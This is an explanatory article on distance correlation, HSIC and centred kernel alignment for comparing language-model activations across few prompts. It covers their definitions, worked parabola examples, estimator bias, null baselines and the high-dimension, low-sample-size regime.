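# Distance correlation and HSIC for comparing high-dimensional data when samples are few

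## Two sets of measurements on the same inputs

Distance correlation and the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measure how strongly two sets of variables depend on each other. The ordinary correlation coefficient compares two columns of numbers and detects only straight-line relations. Distance correlation and HSIC compare whole tables, which may have different numbers of columns, and also detect curved relations. Gretton and colleagues proposed HSIC in machine learning in 2005, and *Measuring and Testing Dependence by Correlation of Distances* (Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov, 2007) introduced distance correlation in statistics. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues brought the idea to the study of neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), where they compared networks using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is HSIC rescaled to lie between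 0 and 1.

Researchers now use these scores to assess whether two models represent the same inputs similarly or rely on the same features. Such studies often have few inputs and thousands of measurements on each, so the scores can be high even when the two sets of measurements are unrelated.

### Two models and 200 prompts

Suppose a researcher gives the same 200 prompts to two language models and records one vector of internal activations per prompt from one layer of each model. With one row per prompt, the first model's vectors form a table X with n = 200 rows and p = 4,096 columns, and the second model's form a table Y with n = 200 rows and q = 2,048 columns. These sizes are ordinary. For example, *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports activations over 200 prompts from a Llama model and a Qwen model of these widths.

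Each row of X and Y is the model's representation of one prompt. The data are paired, meaning that row i of X and row i of Y come from the same prompt. This pairing is the only link between the two tables, so shuffling the rows of Y removes any relation to X but preserves each column's mean, spread and correlations with the other columns of Y. The rows can also hold attributions in the same format. Attributions are scores for how much each input feature, model component or training example contributed to an output.

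Biologists had such tables long before language models existed. *Tests of independence and Beyond* (Josse and Holmes, 2013) uses a data set of 43 brain tumours, with 356 measurements of gene expression and 76 of the genome for each tumour. Among other things, it examines whether tumours that are similar in gene expression are also similar in their genomes. The corresponding question for language models is whether two prompts that lie close together in the first model's layer also lie close together in the second's. This question is appealing partly because it can be answered without matching the columns of one table to those of the other.

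### What column-by-column correlation misses

Pearson's correlation divides the covariance of two columns by the product of their standard deviations, which gives a number from −1 to 1. Correlating column 1 of X with column 1 of Y, column 2 with column 2, and so on would pair the columns arbitrarily, because hidden neurons in different networks have no natural correspondence, as *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) points out. Most measures surveyed in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) ignore the order of the neurons for this reason. In the running example, half the columns of X would also have no matching column in Y.

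Correlating every column of X with every column of Y does not solve the problem. There are about 8.4 million pairs, and with 200 rows the correlation between two unrelated columns is typically about 0.07 away from zero. Among 8.4 million unrelated pairs of normally distributed columns, the largest correlation should reach about 0.36 by chance.

Correlations between individual columns can also miss a real relation. Suppose X has 4,096 uncorrelated columns of equal variance, and Y is X after a random rotation, which leaves every distance between prompts unchanged. Each column of Y is a blend of all the columns of X, so the typical correlation between a column of X and a column of Y is about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. With 200 prompts, that is far below the sampling noise, so almost no single pair of columns would reveal the relation.

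Pearson's correlation can also miss dependence within a single pair of columns. Let x take the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and let y = x². Then x determines y completely, yet their correlation is exactly zero because the falling left half of the curve cancels the rising right half. Tjøstheim, Otneim and Støve (2018), in *Statistical dependence*, simulated 500 points of this relation with added noise and got a correlation of −0.001. Rank correlations were also near zero (−0.03 for Spearman's, −0.02 for Kendall's), since they too detect only a steady rise or fall of one variable with the other. Edelmann, Fokianos and Pitsillou (2017), in *An Updated Literature Review of Distance Correlation*, show a quadratic relation with 1,000 points where Pearson's correlation is near zero and distance correlation is well above zero.

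### Dependence and similarity

X and Y are independent when their joint distribution is the product of their separate distributions, which *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) writes as p(x, y) = p(x)p(y) for every x and y. Knowing X then doesn't change the distribution of Y. If the condition fails, X and Y are dependent. Zero correlation is a weaker condition, as the parabola shows. It implies independence when X and Y are jointly Gaussian, but Tjøstheim and colleagues note that this is no longer true for the multivariate t distribution, which resembles the Gaussian but has heavier tails.

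In 1959 the mathematician Alfréd Rényi proposed seven properties that an ideal measure of dependence should have, three of which Pearson's correlation has. Two of the seven are that the measure equals 0 exactly when the variables are independent and equals 1 whenever either variable is a function of the other.

Similarity is different from dependence. To call two representations similar, we have to decide which differences to ignore. Klabunde and colleagues list the usual candidates: reordering the columns, rotating the whole cloud of points, multiplying everything by one constant, and shifting everything by one vector. Two tables that differ only in the ignored ways should get the top score. The parabola does badly by this standard, even though y depends entirely on x, because the geometry of the x values is quite different from that of the y values. The points x = −2 and x = 2 are as far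 apart as any two in the example, but their y values are the same.

This matters for neural networks because a model with fixed weights computes its activations from the prompt by a fixed rule. If no two prompts produce the same row of X, each row of X identifies its prompt, which determines the row of Y. Y is then a function of X, so an ideal measure in Rényi's sense would return 1 for any two such models, even if one had random, untrained weights. It is therefore hardly worth asking whether two representations of the same prompts are dependent in that strict sense. Researchers want to know how much of the arrangement of the prompts the two models share.

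Distance correlation has properties of both a dependence measure and a similarity measure. Székely and colleagues proved that its population value is 0 only under independence, as a measure of dependence requires, and that its sample value reaches 1 only if one table is a shifted, rescaled and rotated copy of the other, as one would want from a measure of similarity. A score of 0.6 therefore has no simple interpretation as an amount of dependence. It also does not show how alike the models behave, because two models with similar outputs may use dissimilar representations, as Klabunde and colleagues stress.

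### Estimates and their errors

An estimate computed from the 200 prompts in hand can differ from the population quantity, which describes the whole distribution from which the researcher drew them. For example, Tjøstheim and colleagues simulated 500 points from a distribution with a correlation of −0.5 and got a sample correlation of −0.53.

An estimate can be wrong because of bias, the gap between its average over many samples and the true value, or variance, its average squared distance from its own mean. For example, two unrelated, normally distributed columns have a true squared correlation of 0. The estimate can't be negative, so its errors are all upward. With n = 11 rows, it averages 1/(n − 1) = 0.1, which is its bias, and its variance is 0.015. The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, or 0.01 + 0.015 = 0.025. With 201 rows, the bias would fall to 0.005. *Centered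 Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) uses this standard decomposition of the mean squared error to analyse similarity scores.

Distance correlation and CKA have the same problem on a larger scale. Their plug-in estimators, which put the sample directly into the population formula, are biased, and for unrelated tables the bias can be large. Scores therefore need to be compared with a null baseline, the average score that a measure gives to unrelated data of the same size and shape. This baseline differs greatly between measures. One popular alternative is the share of each prompt's k nearest neighbours that the two models have in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that for unrelated tables this overlap averages k/(n − 1), so with 10 neighbours and 200 prompts the baseline is 0.05. For linear CKA, the simplest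 form, a formula in Josse and Holmes implies a baseline of about 0.25 with 200 prompts if each table varies in about 50 effective directions. A score of 0.2 would then be four times the baseline for neighbour overlap but below the baseline for CKA.

The baseline is an average, so a single unrelated pair of tables may score well above it. The p-value accounts for this by giving the probability that unrelated data would score at least as high as the observed data. Researchers usually estimate it by shuffling the rows of one table. If 9 of 199 shuffled pairings score at least as high as the true one, the estimate is (9 + 1)/(199 + 1) = 0.05, the customary threshold for significance. Josse and Holmes warn that a high score is not necessarily significant, because its size also depends on the number of rows and on the correlations within each table.

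Power is the probability that a test detects a dependence that exists. If 100 repetitions of an experiment on related tables would give 80 significant results, the power is 0.8. The theorem that distance correlation is zero only under independence concerns the population value, so it doesn't guarantee high power in a small sample. A test that would detect every kind of dependence with unlimited data can still miss most of them with 200 prompts.

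### Effective dimension

Activations tend to move together, so the number of columns in a table overstates how many directions it varies in. The effective dimension, usually called the participation ratio, corrects for this. It is the squared sum of the eigenvalues of the table's covariance matrix, divided by the sum of their squares. These eigenvalues are the variances along the table's principal directions. Eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 1 give 6²/(16 + 1 + 1) = 2, so this three-column table has the same effective dimension as one with two equally active directions. As *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) explains, the ratio equals the number of columns when all directions are equally active and 1 when only one is.

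In real models, the effective dimension is often a small fraction of the width. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports values of about 98 to 107, out of 768 dimensions, for the early layers of a small transformer in its successful training runs. In failed runs the average was only 30 to 46, and in two of them a single layer collapsed to about one or two directions. For the models of the running example, *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* reports 57 to 63 directions out of 4,096 for Llama and 116 to 139 out of 2,048 for Qwen. Those figures use a different definition, the number of singular values above a fixed cut-off, and they could not have exceeded 200 because there were only 200 prompts.

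Effective dimension is itself an estimate, and using few prompts biases it downwards. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) derives an approximation for this bias. In the simplest case, the reciprocal of the naive estimate is the reciprocal of the true value, plus one over the number of inputs, plus one over the number of neurons. A layer of 4,096 neurons with a true effective dimension of 100 would therefore appear to have about 66 when measured on 200 prompts. *Intention Collapse* (2026) checks for this problem by recomputing the participation ratio on subsamples of 25 to 200 examples to see whether it holds steady. This is a sensible check, but a stable figure can still be too low.

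### Few rows, many columns

Statisticians call this regime "high dimension, low sample size". *The Remarkable Simplicity of Very High Dimensional Data* (2008) credits the label to Hall, Marron and Neeman. *Asymptotic Properties of Support Vector Machines in High-Dimension, Low-Sample-Size Settings* (2026) describes it as having a dimension much larger than the sample size, so that methods that rely on large-sample theory stop working. The problem arose early in genetics and medical imaging. Comparisons of neural networks often fall into this regime too, even with more than 200 samples. Following an earlier study, Gröger and colleagues compared vision and language models on 1,024 image–text pairs, with ratios of columns to rows from 0.19 to 8.

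The covariance matrix of 4,096 columns has about 8.4 million distinct entries, but table X contains only about 820,000 numbers from which to estimate them. With only 200 rows, the columns of X can also, in general, be combined to reproduce any list of 200 values exactly, even random noise. Canonical correlation analysis, the classical method for comparing two tables, finds the weighted sums of columns in X and in Y that correlate best. In the running example, it would therefore find perfect correlations whether or not the models had anything in common. Kornblith and colleagues proved more generally that no measure that stays the same under every invertible linear change of the columns can give meaningful similarities once the columns outnumber the rows.

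Distance correlation and HSIC avoid that problem because they compare the tables through the distances or similarities between prompts, which change when the columns are reweighted. Like distance correlation, mutual information is zero only when X and Y are independent, but its definition involves their joint density, which is very hard to estimate in thousands of dimensions. Nearest-neighbour overlap uses only the list of each prompt's nearest neighbours, whereas distance correlation and HSIC use the numerical values for all 19,900 pairs of prompts.

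## Distance correlation: definition, calculation and meaning

Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov derived distance correlation from the definition of independence, which is why a population value of zero rules out every kind of dependence.

### The population definition

We treat each pair of rows as one draw of two random vectors, X with p entries and Y with q entries. The characteristic function of X is the average of the complex exponential exp(i⟨t, X⟩), where t is a vector of p frequencies and ⟨t, X⟩ is its dot product with X. Every distribution has a characteristic function, and no two distributions share one. Let g(t) be the characteristic function of X, h(s) that of Y, and f(t, s) their joint characteristic function, the average of exp(i⟨t, X⟩ + i⟨s, Y⟩). X and Y are independent exactly when f(t, s) = g(t)h(s) for all t and s.

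Székely and colleagues define the distance covariance V(X, Y) as the square root of a weighted total of the squared gaps between the two sides of that equation:

V²(X, Y) = (1/C) ∫∫ |f(t, s) − g(t)h(s)|² / (|t|^(p+1) |s|^(q+1)) dt ds

Here |t| is the length of the vector t, and C is a constant that depends only on p and q (it is π² when each table has one column). Distance correlation then divides by the same quantity computed for each vector with itself, much as Pearson's correlation divides by standard deviations:

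dCor(X, Y) = V(X, Y) / √(V(X, X) · V(Y, Y))

The result lies between 0 and 1. If X or Y is constant, the denominator is zero, and dCor is 0 by convention.

The squared gap is never negative and its weight is always positive, so the integral can be zero only if the gap is zero at almost every frequency. Characteristic functions are continuous, so the gap is then zero at every frequency, which means X and Y are independent.

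Most alternatives to this weight fail. With a weight whose total is finite, measuring both X and Y in ever larger units would push the resulting coefficient towards the absolute value of Pearson's correlation, so a dependent but uncorrelated pair could have a coefficient arbitrarily close to zero. The weight above has an infinite total, and its coefficient does not depend on the units. According to Edelmann and colleagues, it is, up to a constant, the only weight for which V² is unchanged by shifts and rotations and scales in proportion to the data.

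An infinite total weight could make the integral infinite too. The integral is finite if X and Y have finite first moments, that is, if their average lengths E|X| and E|Y| are finite. Janson (2019) points out in *On distance covariance in metric and Hilbert spaces* that without this condition the integral still exists but may be infinite. The Cauchy distribution, for example, fails the condition because its tails are so heavy that its mean does not exist. For such data, Székely and colleagues suggest raising the distances to a power below 1 or first transforming the variables to make them bounded.

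### From frequencies to distances

Nobody needs to compute that integral. Székely and colleagues use the fact that if one integrates (1 − cos⟨t, x⟩)/|t|^(p+1) over all frequencies t, the result is a constant times |x|. Expanding the squared gap produces cosines of differences between independent draws, and each cosine integrates to a distance. Let (X′, Y′) and (X″, Y″) be two further independent draws of the pair. Write a for the distance |X − X′|, b for |Y − Y′| and b″ for |Y − Y″|. Then

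V²(X, Y) = E[ab] + E[a] · E[b] − 2E[ab″]

For two language models, the first term multiplies the distance between two prompts in one model by the distance between the same two prompts in the other. The second term multiplies the two average distances. The third multiplies a distance in one model by a distance in the other, where the two pairs of prompts share only one prompt. If X and Y are independent, all three expectations equal the same number m, and the formula gives m + m − 2m = 0. The converse, that zero implies independence, is much less obvious and follows from the integral.

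Székely and colleagues state this formula for variables with finite second moments, which ensures that the products of distances have finite averages. Janson shows that an equivalent version, which centres the distances before multiplying them, needs only finite first moments.

Székely and Rizzo (2009), in *Brownian distance covariance*, derived the same quantity from random paths. For two single columns X and Y, they take two independent paths W and W′ from Brownian motion, the standard model of a continuous random walk. They then square the ordinary covariance of W(X) and W′(Y) and average over the random paths. If X and Y have finite second moments and the paths are scaled to have twice the usual variance, this average equals V². Replacing both paths with the straight line W(x) = W′(x) = x would give the square of the ordinary covariance. Random paths bend in many different ways, and some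 of them turn a curved relation between X and Y into a covariance, which helps explain why distance covariance responds to curved relations.

### Calculating it from a sample

The plug-in estimate has four steps.

1. Compute a(k, l), the Euclidean distance between rows k and l of X, and b(k, l), the distance between the same rows of Y. With 200 prompts this gives two 200 × 200 matrices, however many columns the tables have.
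2. Double-centre each matrix. From each a(k, l), subtract the mean of row k and the mean of column l, then add the mean of the whole matrix. Call the result A(k, l), and obtain B(k, l) from b(k, l) in the same way. Every row and column of A and B now sums to zero.
3. Multiply A and B entry by entry and average all n² products. This average is the squared distance covariance.
4. Divide it by the square root of (average of A² × average of B²). This gives the squared distance correlation, and its square root is dCor.

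The row mean that step 2 removes is a prompt's average distance from all the prompts. A positive A(k, l) therefore means that prompts k and l are further apart than expected from their average distances.

Double centring is needed because the covariance of the two sets of distances can be zero even when X and Y are dependent. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2024) give an example in *Distance Covariance, Independence, and Pairwise Differences*, with equal probability on the points (−1, 1), (1, 1), (0, 0.6) and (0, −1). X and Y are dependent, since y must be 1 when x is −1 but can be 0.6 or −1 when x is 0. The covariance of |X − X′| and |Y − Y′| is zero, but with double centring the squared distance covariance is 0.1, which corresponds to a dCor of about 0.51.

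Székely and colleagues proved that the average in step 3 equals the original integral computed with the sample's characteristic functions, so it can't be negative. It approaches the population value as n grows but is biased upwards in small samples.

Published values are not always comparable because some works omit the final square root, so the same result can appear as a dCor of 0.5 or a squared value of 0.25. Székely and colleagues take the square root for both distance covariance and dCor. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw prefer to leave it out of both, and Janson leaves it out of distance covariance. Software also varies. In the R package energy, the function dcor returns dCor, whereas bcdcor returns a bias-corrected estimate of its square (Monroy-Castillo, Jácome and Cao, 2024, *Improved distance correlation estimation*).

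### Four points on a parabola

Let x = (−2, −1, 1, 2) and y = x² = (4, 1, 1, 4). Pearson's correlation is 0, as it was for the five-point parabola earlier.

The distances between the x values, with their row means, are:

| x | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The mean of the whole matrix is 1.75. The first entry of A is therefore 0 − 2 − 2 + 1.75 = −2.25, and the second is 1 − 2 − 1.5 + 1.75 = −0.75. The full matrix A is:

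| A | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2.25 | −0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| −1 | −0.75 | −1.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.75 | −1.25 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.25 | −0.75 | −2.25 |

The distances between the y values are all 0 or 3, and every row mean is 1.5, as is the overall mean. Double centring therefore just subtracts 1.5 from each entry:

| B | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
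| −2 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |

The products in the first row are 3.375, −1.125, 1.875 and −2.625, which add up to 1.5. Each of the other rows also adds up to 1.5, so the total is 6 and the squared distance covariance is 6/16 = 0.375. The formula in expected distances gives the same answer: 3 + 2.625 − 2 × 2.625 = 0.375.

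The squared entries of A average 29/16 = 1.8125, and those of B average 2.25. The squared distance correlation is therefore 0.375/√(1.8125 × 2.25) ≈ 0.186, and dCor is √0.186, or about 0.43.

If these four points, each with probability 1/4, are the whole distribution, then 0.43 is the population value, and a population value above zero proves dependence. If they are a sample of four, 0.43 does not show dependence, because the true pairing's dCor is no higher than that of any other pairing. Shuffling the y values gives either 0.43 or 0.96, with an average of 0.61 over all 24 orderings.

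The diagonal entries, which compare each point with itself, contribute 10.5 to the total of 6, and the other entries contribute −4.5. The plug-in estimator of 2007 keeps the diagonal. Huo and Székely (2014), in *Fast Computing for Distance Covariance*, and Monroy-Castillo and colleagues both print this estimator's formula with the diagonal set to zero. Here, that version would give a squared distance covariance of −0.28, which has no real square root. The formula in a later paper is therefore worth checking before implementing it.

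### When dCor equals 1

A sample dCor of 1 requires Y = a + bXC, where a is the shift, b the nonzero scaling factor and C an orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation or reflection. Székely and colleagues prove this as follows. Step 4 has the same form as a correlation coefficient between the entries of A and B, so it can reach 1 only if A is a constant multiple of B. After rescaling, each distance in X then equals the matching distance in Y, plus a term that depends only on row k and a term that depends only on row l. The distance from a point to itself is zero in both tables, so these terms must be zero. The two sets of points therefore have identical distances, and a shift, rotation or reflection maps one onto the other.

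The two tables can have different numbers of columns. A model with 4,096 columns and one with 2,048 can reach a dCor of 1 if their points span the same number of dimensions, because the extra columns then add no new directions. *Notes on the interpretation of dependence measures* (Böttcher, 2020) lists the same condition for the population value.

This is a much stricter condition than Y being a function of X, or even an increasing function of X. If x is still (−2, −1, 1, 2) and y = x³ = (−8, −1, 1, 8), both variables put the points in the same order, so Spearman's rank correlation is 1. But the two outer gaps are half as wide as the middle one in x and 3.5 times as wide in y. The distances are therefore not proportional, and dCor is 0.93, slightly below Pearson's 0.94. Cope (2009), in *Discussion of: Brownian distance covariance*, argues that for monotone relations like this one, correlating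 distances differs little from correlating the original values, so dCor offers no real advantage over Pearson's correlation.

Columns that take only two values are an exception. Any one-to-one relation between two such columns is a shift and a rescaling, and Székely and colleagues note that dCor for two-valued columns equals the absolute value of Pearson's correlation.

For representations, the theorem means that multiplying all of a layer's activations by 10 leaves dCor unchanged, but multiplying a single neuron's activations by 10 generally does not. The second change loses no information, but it alters the distances. Székely and Rizzo describe a version of dCor that is unaffected by such changes because it first rescales each table by the inverse square root of its covariance matrix. With 200 prompts and thousands of columns, the sample covariance matrix has no inverse, so this version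 can't be used.

### What values between 0 and 1 mean

Only for particular families of distributions does a value such as 0.45 correspond to a familiar quantity. If X and Y are single columns with a joint normal distribution and Pearson correlation r, Székely and colleagues showed that

dCor² = [r·arcsin(r) + √(1 − r²) − r·arcsin(r/2) − √(4 − r²) + 1] / (1 + π/3 − √3)

This gives a dCor of about 0.09 for r = 0.1, 0.45 for r = 0.5, 0.75 for r = 0.8 and 0.87 for r = 0.9. For normal data, dCor is always between about 0.89|r| and |r|.

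The conversion between Pearson correlation and dCor does not hold outside the normal family. Monroy-Castillo and colleagues cite a proof that for any fixed Pearson correlation strictly between −1 and 1, dCor can take any value strictly between 0 and 1. dCor is often low even for strong nonlinear relations. For y = x² with x spread evenly from −1 to 1, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw obtain a squared dCor of 0.2415, so dCor is about 0.49. A normal pair with r of about 0.54 has the same dCor, although X explains only 29% of the variance of Y in that pair and all of it in the parabola.

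Huo and Székely simulated several other shapes with 10,000 points each and applied an unbiased estimator of the squared distance covariance. The noise in their curves lowers the scores somewhat, but sampling error should be small with this many points.

| Relation | Pearson | dCor |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, strongly correlated | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Thickened parabola | 0.01 | 0.42 |
| Thickened rippled curve | 0.01 | 0.33 |
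| Two diverging parabolas | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Thickened circle | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Rotated, evenly filled rectangle | 0.00 | 0.14 |

The circle scores low because points with nearly the same x can lie at the top and bottom of the circle, far apart in y. Real measurements can also score low despite a close relation. Székely and Rizzo analysed 35 measurements of how much light passes through a material at different wavelengths. The points follow a bell-shaped curve so closely that the relation looks almost deterministic. Pearson's correlation was 0.04 (p = 0.84). Distance correlation detected the relation (p = 0.021), but dCor was only 0.43.

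A low dCor can therefore mean either a weak relation or a strong one that rearranges the distances. Böttcher also argues that "strength of dependence" is not well defined in general, because variables are either dependent or independent. He kept the underlying dependence between pairs of variables the same and changed only their individual distributions, for example from normal to uniform or exponential, and the scores changed systematically. They also changed when two columns of X became more correlated with each other, even though each column's correlation with Y stayed at 0.5. This complicates ranking pairs of layers by dCor, since layers differ both in their distributions and in the correlations among their neurons.

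Böttcher concludes that, for vectors, only the p-values of independence tests always have a clear interpretation. Those p-values suit a researcher who wants to know whether any dependence exists, but they are less helpful for comparing two models given the same prompts, because the models' representations are almost certain to be dependent. In that case, dCor is better read as a score for how well the distances agree. Comparisons of these scores are most reliable between pairs of tables with similar distributions and the same number of rows.

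### Computing cost

The direct method computes and stores every pairwise distance, so its time and memory grow with n². Each matrix has only 40,000 entries with 200 prompts, but 100 million with 10,000 prompts, which takes about 0.8 gigabytes at 8 bytes per entry. The number of columns affects the amount of computation only in step 1, where, with 200 prompts, each of the first model's 19,900 distances involves 4,096 coordinates.

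For two single columns, there is a much faster method. Sorting the x values removes the absolute value signs in |x(k) − x(l)|, so running totals can replace the full list of pairs. Huo and Székely used this idea to cut the time to the order of n log n, and their program handled about a million points in under three and a half minutes on a laptop. *A fast algorithm for computing distance correlation* (2018) proves that the plug-in estimate can be computed equally fast. Neither method works directly on vectors of activations, because points in many dimensions have no single order. Edelmann and colleagues work around this by projecting the vectors onto K random lines and applying the fast method to each, which takes time of the order of Kn log n. With a few hundred prompts, the direct method is fast enough that this workaround is unnecessary.

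## HSIC and centred kernel alignment

Distance covariance compares two tables using the distances between their rows. HSIC uses similarities between rows instead, and the researcher chooses the function that measures similarity. One choice gives distance covariance, and another leads to linear CKA, the version of CKA that most studies of neural networks report.

### Kernels and feature spaces

A kernel k(x, x′) takes two data points and returns a number that scores their similarity. The simplest is the linear kernel, which is the dot product x · x′. The other common choice is the Gaussian kernel, also known as the RBF kernel:

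k(x, x′) = exp(−|x − x′|² / (2σ²))

It equals 1 when the two points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls.

A kernel k must be symmetric, and the sum of wᵢwⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs must never be negative, for any points xᵢ and weights wᵢ. By a classical theorem, there is then a map φ that turns each data point into a list of features, such that k(x, x′) is the dot product of φ(x) and φ(x′). The space of these lists is called the feature space. For example, if x is a single number, the kernel xx′ + x²x′² is the dot product of (x, x²) and (x′, x′²).

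The Gaussian kernel gives each point an infinitely long list of features, so, as *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) explains, we compute the kernel directly for each pair of points without writing out the features. With 200 prompts, this gives a 200 × 200 kernel matrix K for the first model and another, L, for the second.

### From features to HSIC

HSIC, which Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues (2005), in *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms*, introduced, is the total squared covariance between the features of X and the features of Y. If φ gives the features of X and ψ those of Y, then

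HSIC(X, Y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ cov(φᵢ(X), ψⱼ(Y))²

These covariances form the cross-covariance matrix of the two feature spaces. With infinitely many features, the matrix becomes an operator, and the sum of the squared covariances is its squared Hilbert-Schmidt norm.

The four-point parabola from the last section, x = (−2, −1, 1, 2) and y = x², shows why features help. With linear kernels, each variable's only feature is itself, so HSIC is cov(x, y)² = 0. If we give x the two features x and x², HSIC also includes the squared covariance of x² with y. That covariance is the variance of y, 2.25, so HSIC is 0² + 2.25² ≈ 5.06. HSIC adds up the squares of ordinary linear covariances between features, which can be curved functions of the original columns.

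The same quantity has a form without features:

HSIC(X, Y) = E[uv] + E[u] · E[v] − 2E[uv″]

Here u is the similarity k(X, X′), while v and v″ are the similarities of Y to Y′ and to Y″ under l, the kernel for Y. The primes mark independent draws as before. This is the formula for squared distance covariance with similarities in place of distances. The plug-in estimate also follows the same steps, with the kernel matrices K and L in place of the distance matrices. In matrix notation,

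HSIC = (1/n²) tr(KHLH)

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and H is the identity matrix with 1/n subtracted from every entry. Multiplying a matrix by H on both sides double-centres it. Kornblith and colleagues divide by (n − 1)² instead of n², which raises the result by about 1% when n = 200. The plug-in estimate is biased upwards, and an unbiased version leaves out each point's comparison with itself. Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues (2007), in *A Kernel Statistical Test of Independence*, built a significance test on HSIC whose cost grows with n².

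With linear kernels, HSIC is the sum of the squared covariances between every column of X and every column of Y. The running example has 8.4 million of these squared covariances, but the formula computes their sum from two matrices of 40,000 entries each.

### When zero means independence

With linear kernels, HSIC is zero whenever no column of X correlates with any column of Y, but X and Y can still be dependent, as in the parabola example. Ruling out every kind of dependence requires kernels with richer features.

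*Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* (Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues, 2013) treats HSIC as the squared distance between two average feature vectors. One is averaged over the joint distribution of X and Y, and the other over the distribution they would have if they were independent. A kernel is characteristic if no two distributions share an average feature vector. If the kernels for X and Y are both characteristic, HSIC is zero only when X and Y are independent. The linear kernel is not characteristic, because its average feature vector is the mean, which many distributions share. The Gaussian kernel and the Laplacian kernel, exp(−|x − x′|/σ), are both characteristic.

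The proof for the Gaussian kernel is the same as for distance covariance, except that the weight on the frequencies is a bell-shaped curve, which is also positive everywhere. Unlike the weight for distance covariance, this one has a finite total, so Gaussian HSIC is finite for any data, even for the Cauchy distribution. The finite total also makes Gaussian HSIC depend on the units of measurement, so the researcher has to choose a bandwidth that suits the data.

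### Distance covariance as a special case

The weight in distance covariance has an infinite total, and no kernel that depends only on the difference x − x′ can produce it. For this reason, the relation between the two measures was unclear for some years. Sejdinovic and colleagues settled it with a kernel that depends on position. They fix any reference point x₀ and define

k(x, x′) = ½(|x − x₀| + |x′ − x₀| − |x − x′|)

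If both tables use this distance-induced kernel, the squared distance covariance is exactly 4 × HSIC. Double centring removes every term that depends on only one of the two points, so the kernel's first two terms disappear, along with x₀. Each centred kernel matrix is then −½ times the centred distance matrix, so each product of entries is a quarter of the corresponding product in the distance covariance. For the parabola, the squared distance covariance was 0.375, so HSIC with this kernel is about 0.094.

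For a single column with x₀ = 0, the distance-induced kernel is also the covariance between the values of a standard Brownian path at x and x′. This agrees with the random-path derivation in the last section, which used paths with twice the usual variance. Doubling the variance doubles both kernels, which gives the factor of 4.

The distance-induced kernel belongs to a family in which |x − x′|^q replaces the distance, with q between 0 and 2. Ordinary distance covariance uses q = 1. At the upper limit, q = 2, setting x₀ = 0 reduces the kernel to the dot product and gives linear HSIC. This is the only member of the family for which a value of zero does not imply independence.

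A kernel can also be converted into a distance. For any kernel, k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′) is the squared distance between the feature lists of x and x′. For the Gaussian kernel this is 2 − 2exp(−|x − x′|²/(2σ²)), which rises with the distance between x and x′ and levels off at 2. Gaussian HSIC is therefore a quarter of the squared distance covariance computed with this quantity as the distance, so all pairs of points more than a few bandwidths apart count as about equally distant.

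Sejdinovic and colleagues point out that kernels also exist for text strings and graphs. HSIC could therefore measure the dependence between a model's activations and the wording of the prompts.

### Centred kernel alignment

HSIC has no fixed scale. Doubling all of one model's activations quadruples linear HSIC, although nothing about the arrangement of the prompts has changed. CKA removes this effect by dividing by each table's HSIC with itself:

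CKA(X, Y) = HSIC(X, Y) / √(HSIC(X, X) · HSIC(Y, Y))

*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) credits this definition to Cortes and colleagues (2012), who centred the kernel matrices in an earlier alignment score. With a linear kernel, CKA equals the RV coefficient, which statisticians have used since 1976.

An experiment by Kornblith and colleagues shows how much CKA's normalization matters. They trained ten image classifiers with the same design from different random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they checked whether the most similar layer of another network was the one at the same depth. It was in 99.3% of cases when similarity was measured with linear CKA, but in only 22.2% with linear HSIC, which lacks the normalization.

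If each centred kernel matrix is treated as a long vector, CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes it. Unlike cosines in general, plug-in CKA cannot be negative, because HSIC is a sum of squares. With the distance-induced kernel, the factors of 4 cancel and CKA equals the squared distance correlation. The parabola's dCor of 0.43 thus corresponds to a CKA of 0.19. When a study reports both measures, dCor² is the number to compare with CKA.

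CKA stays the same if one shifts, rotates or reflects a table, reorders its columns, or multiplies the whole table by a constant. (For Gaussian CKA, multiplying by a constant has no effect only if the bandwidth scales with the data.) Linear CKA equals 1 under the same condition as dCor, when one table is a shifted, rotated and rescaled copy of the other. For example, the rotated table in the first section had a typical column-to-column correlation of only 0.016 with the original, but its linear CKA with the original is exactly 1.

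Rescaling a single column changes CKA. Suppose X has two uncorrelated columns of equal variance, and Y is X with its first column multiplied by 10. Linear CKA between them is 101/(√2 × √10,001), or about 0.71. Replacing the first column with 100 copies of itself instead gives the same value. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves more generally that rescaling or duplicating features reweights their contributions to linear CKA.

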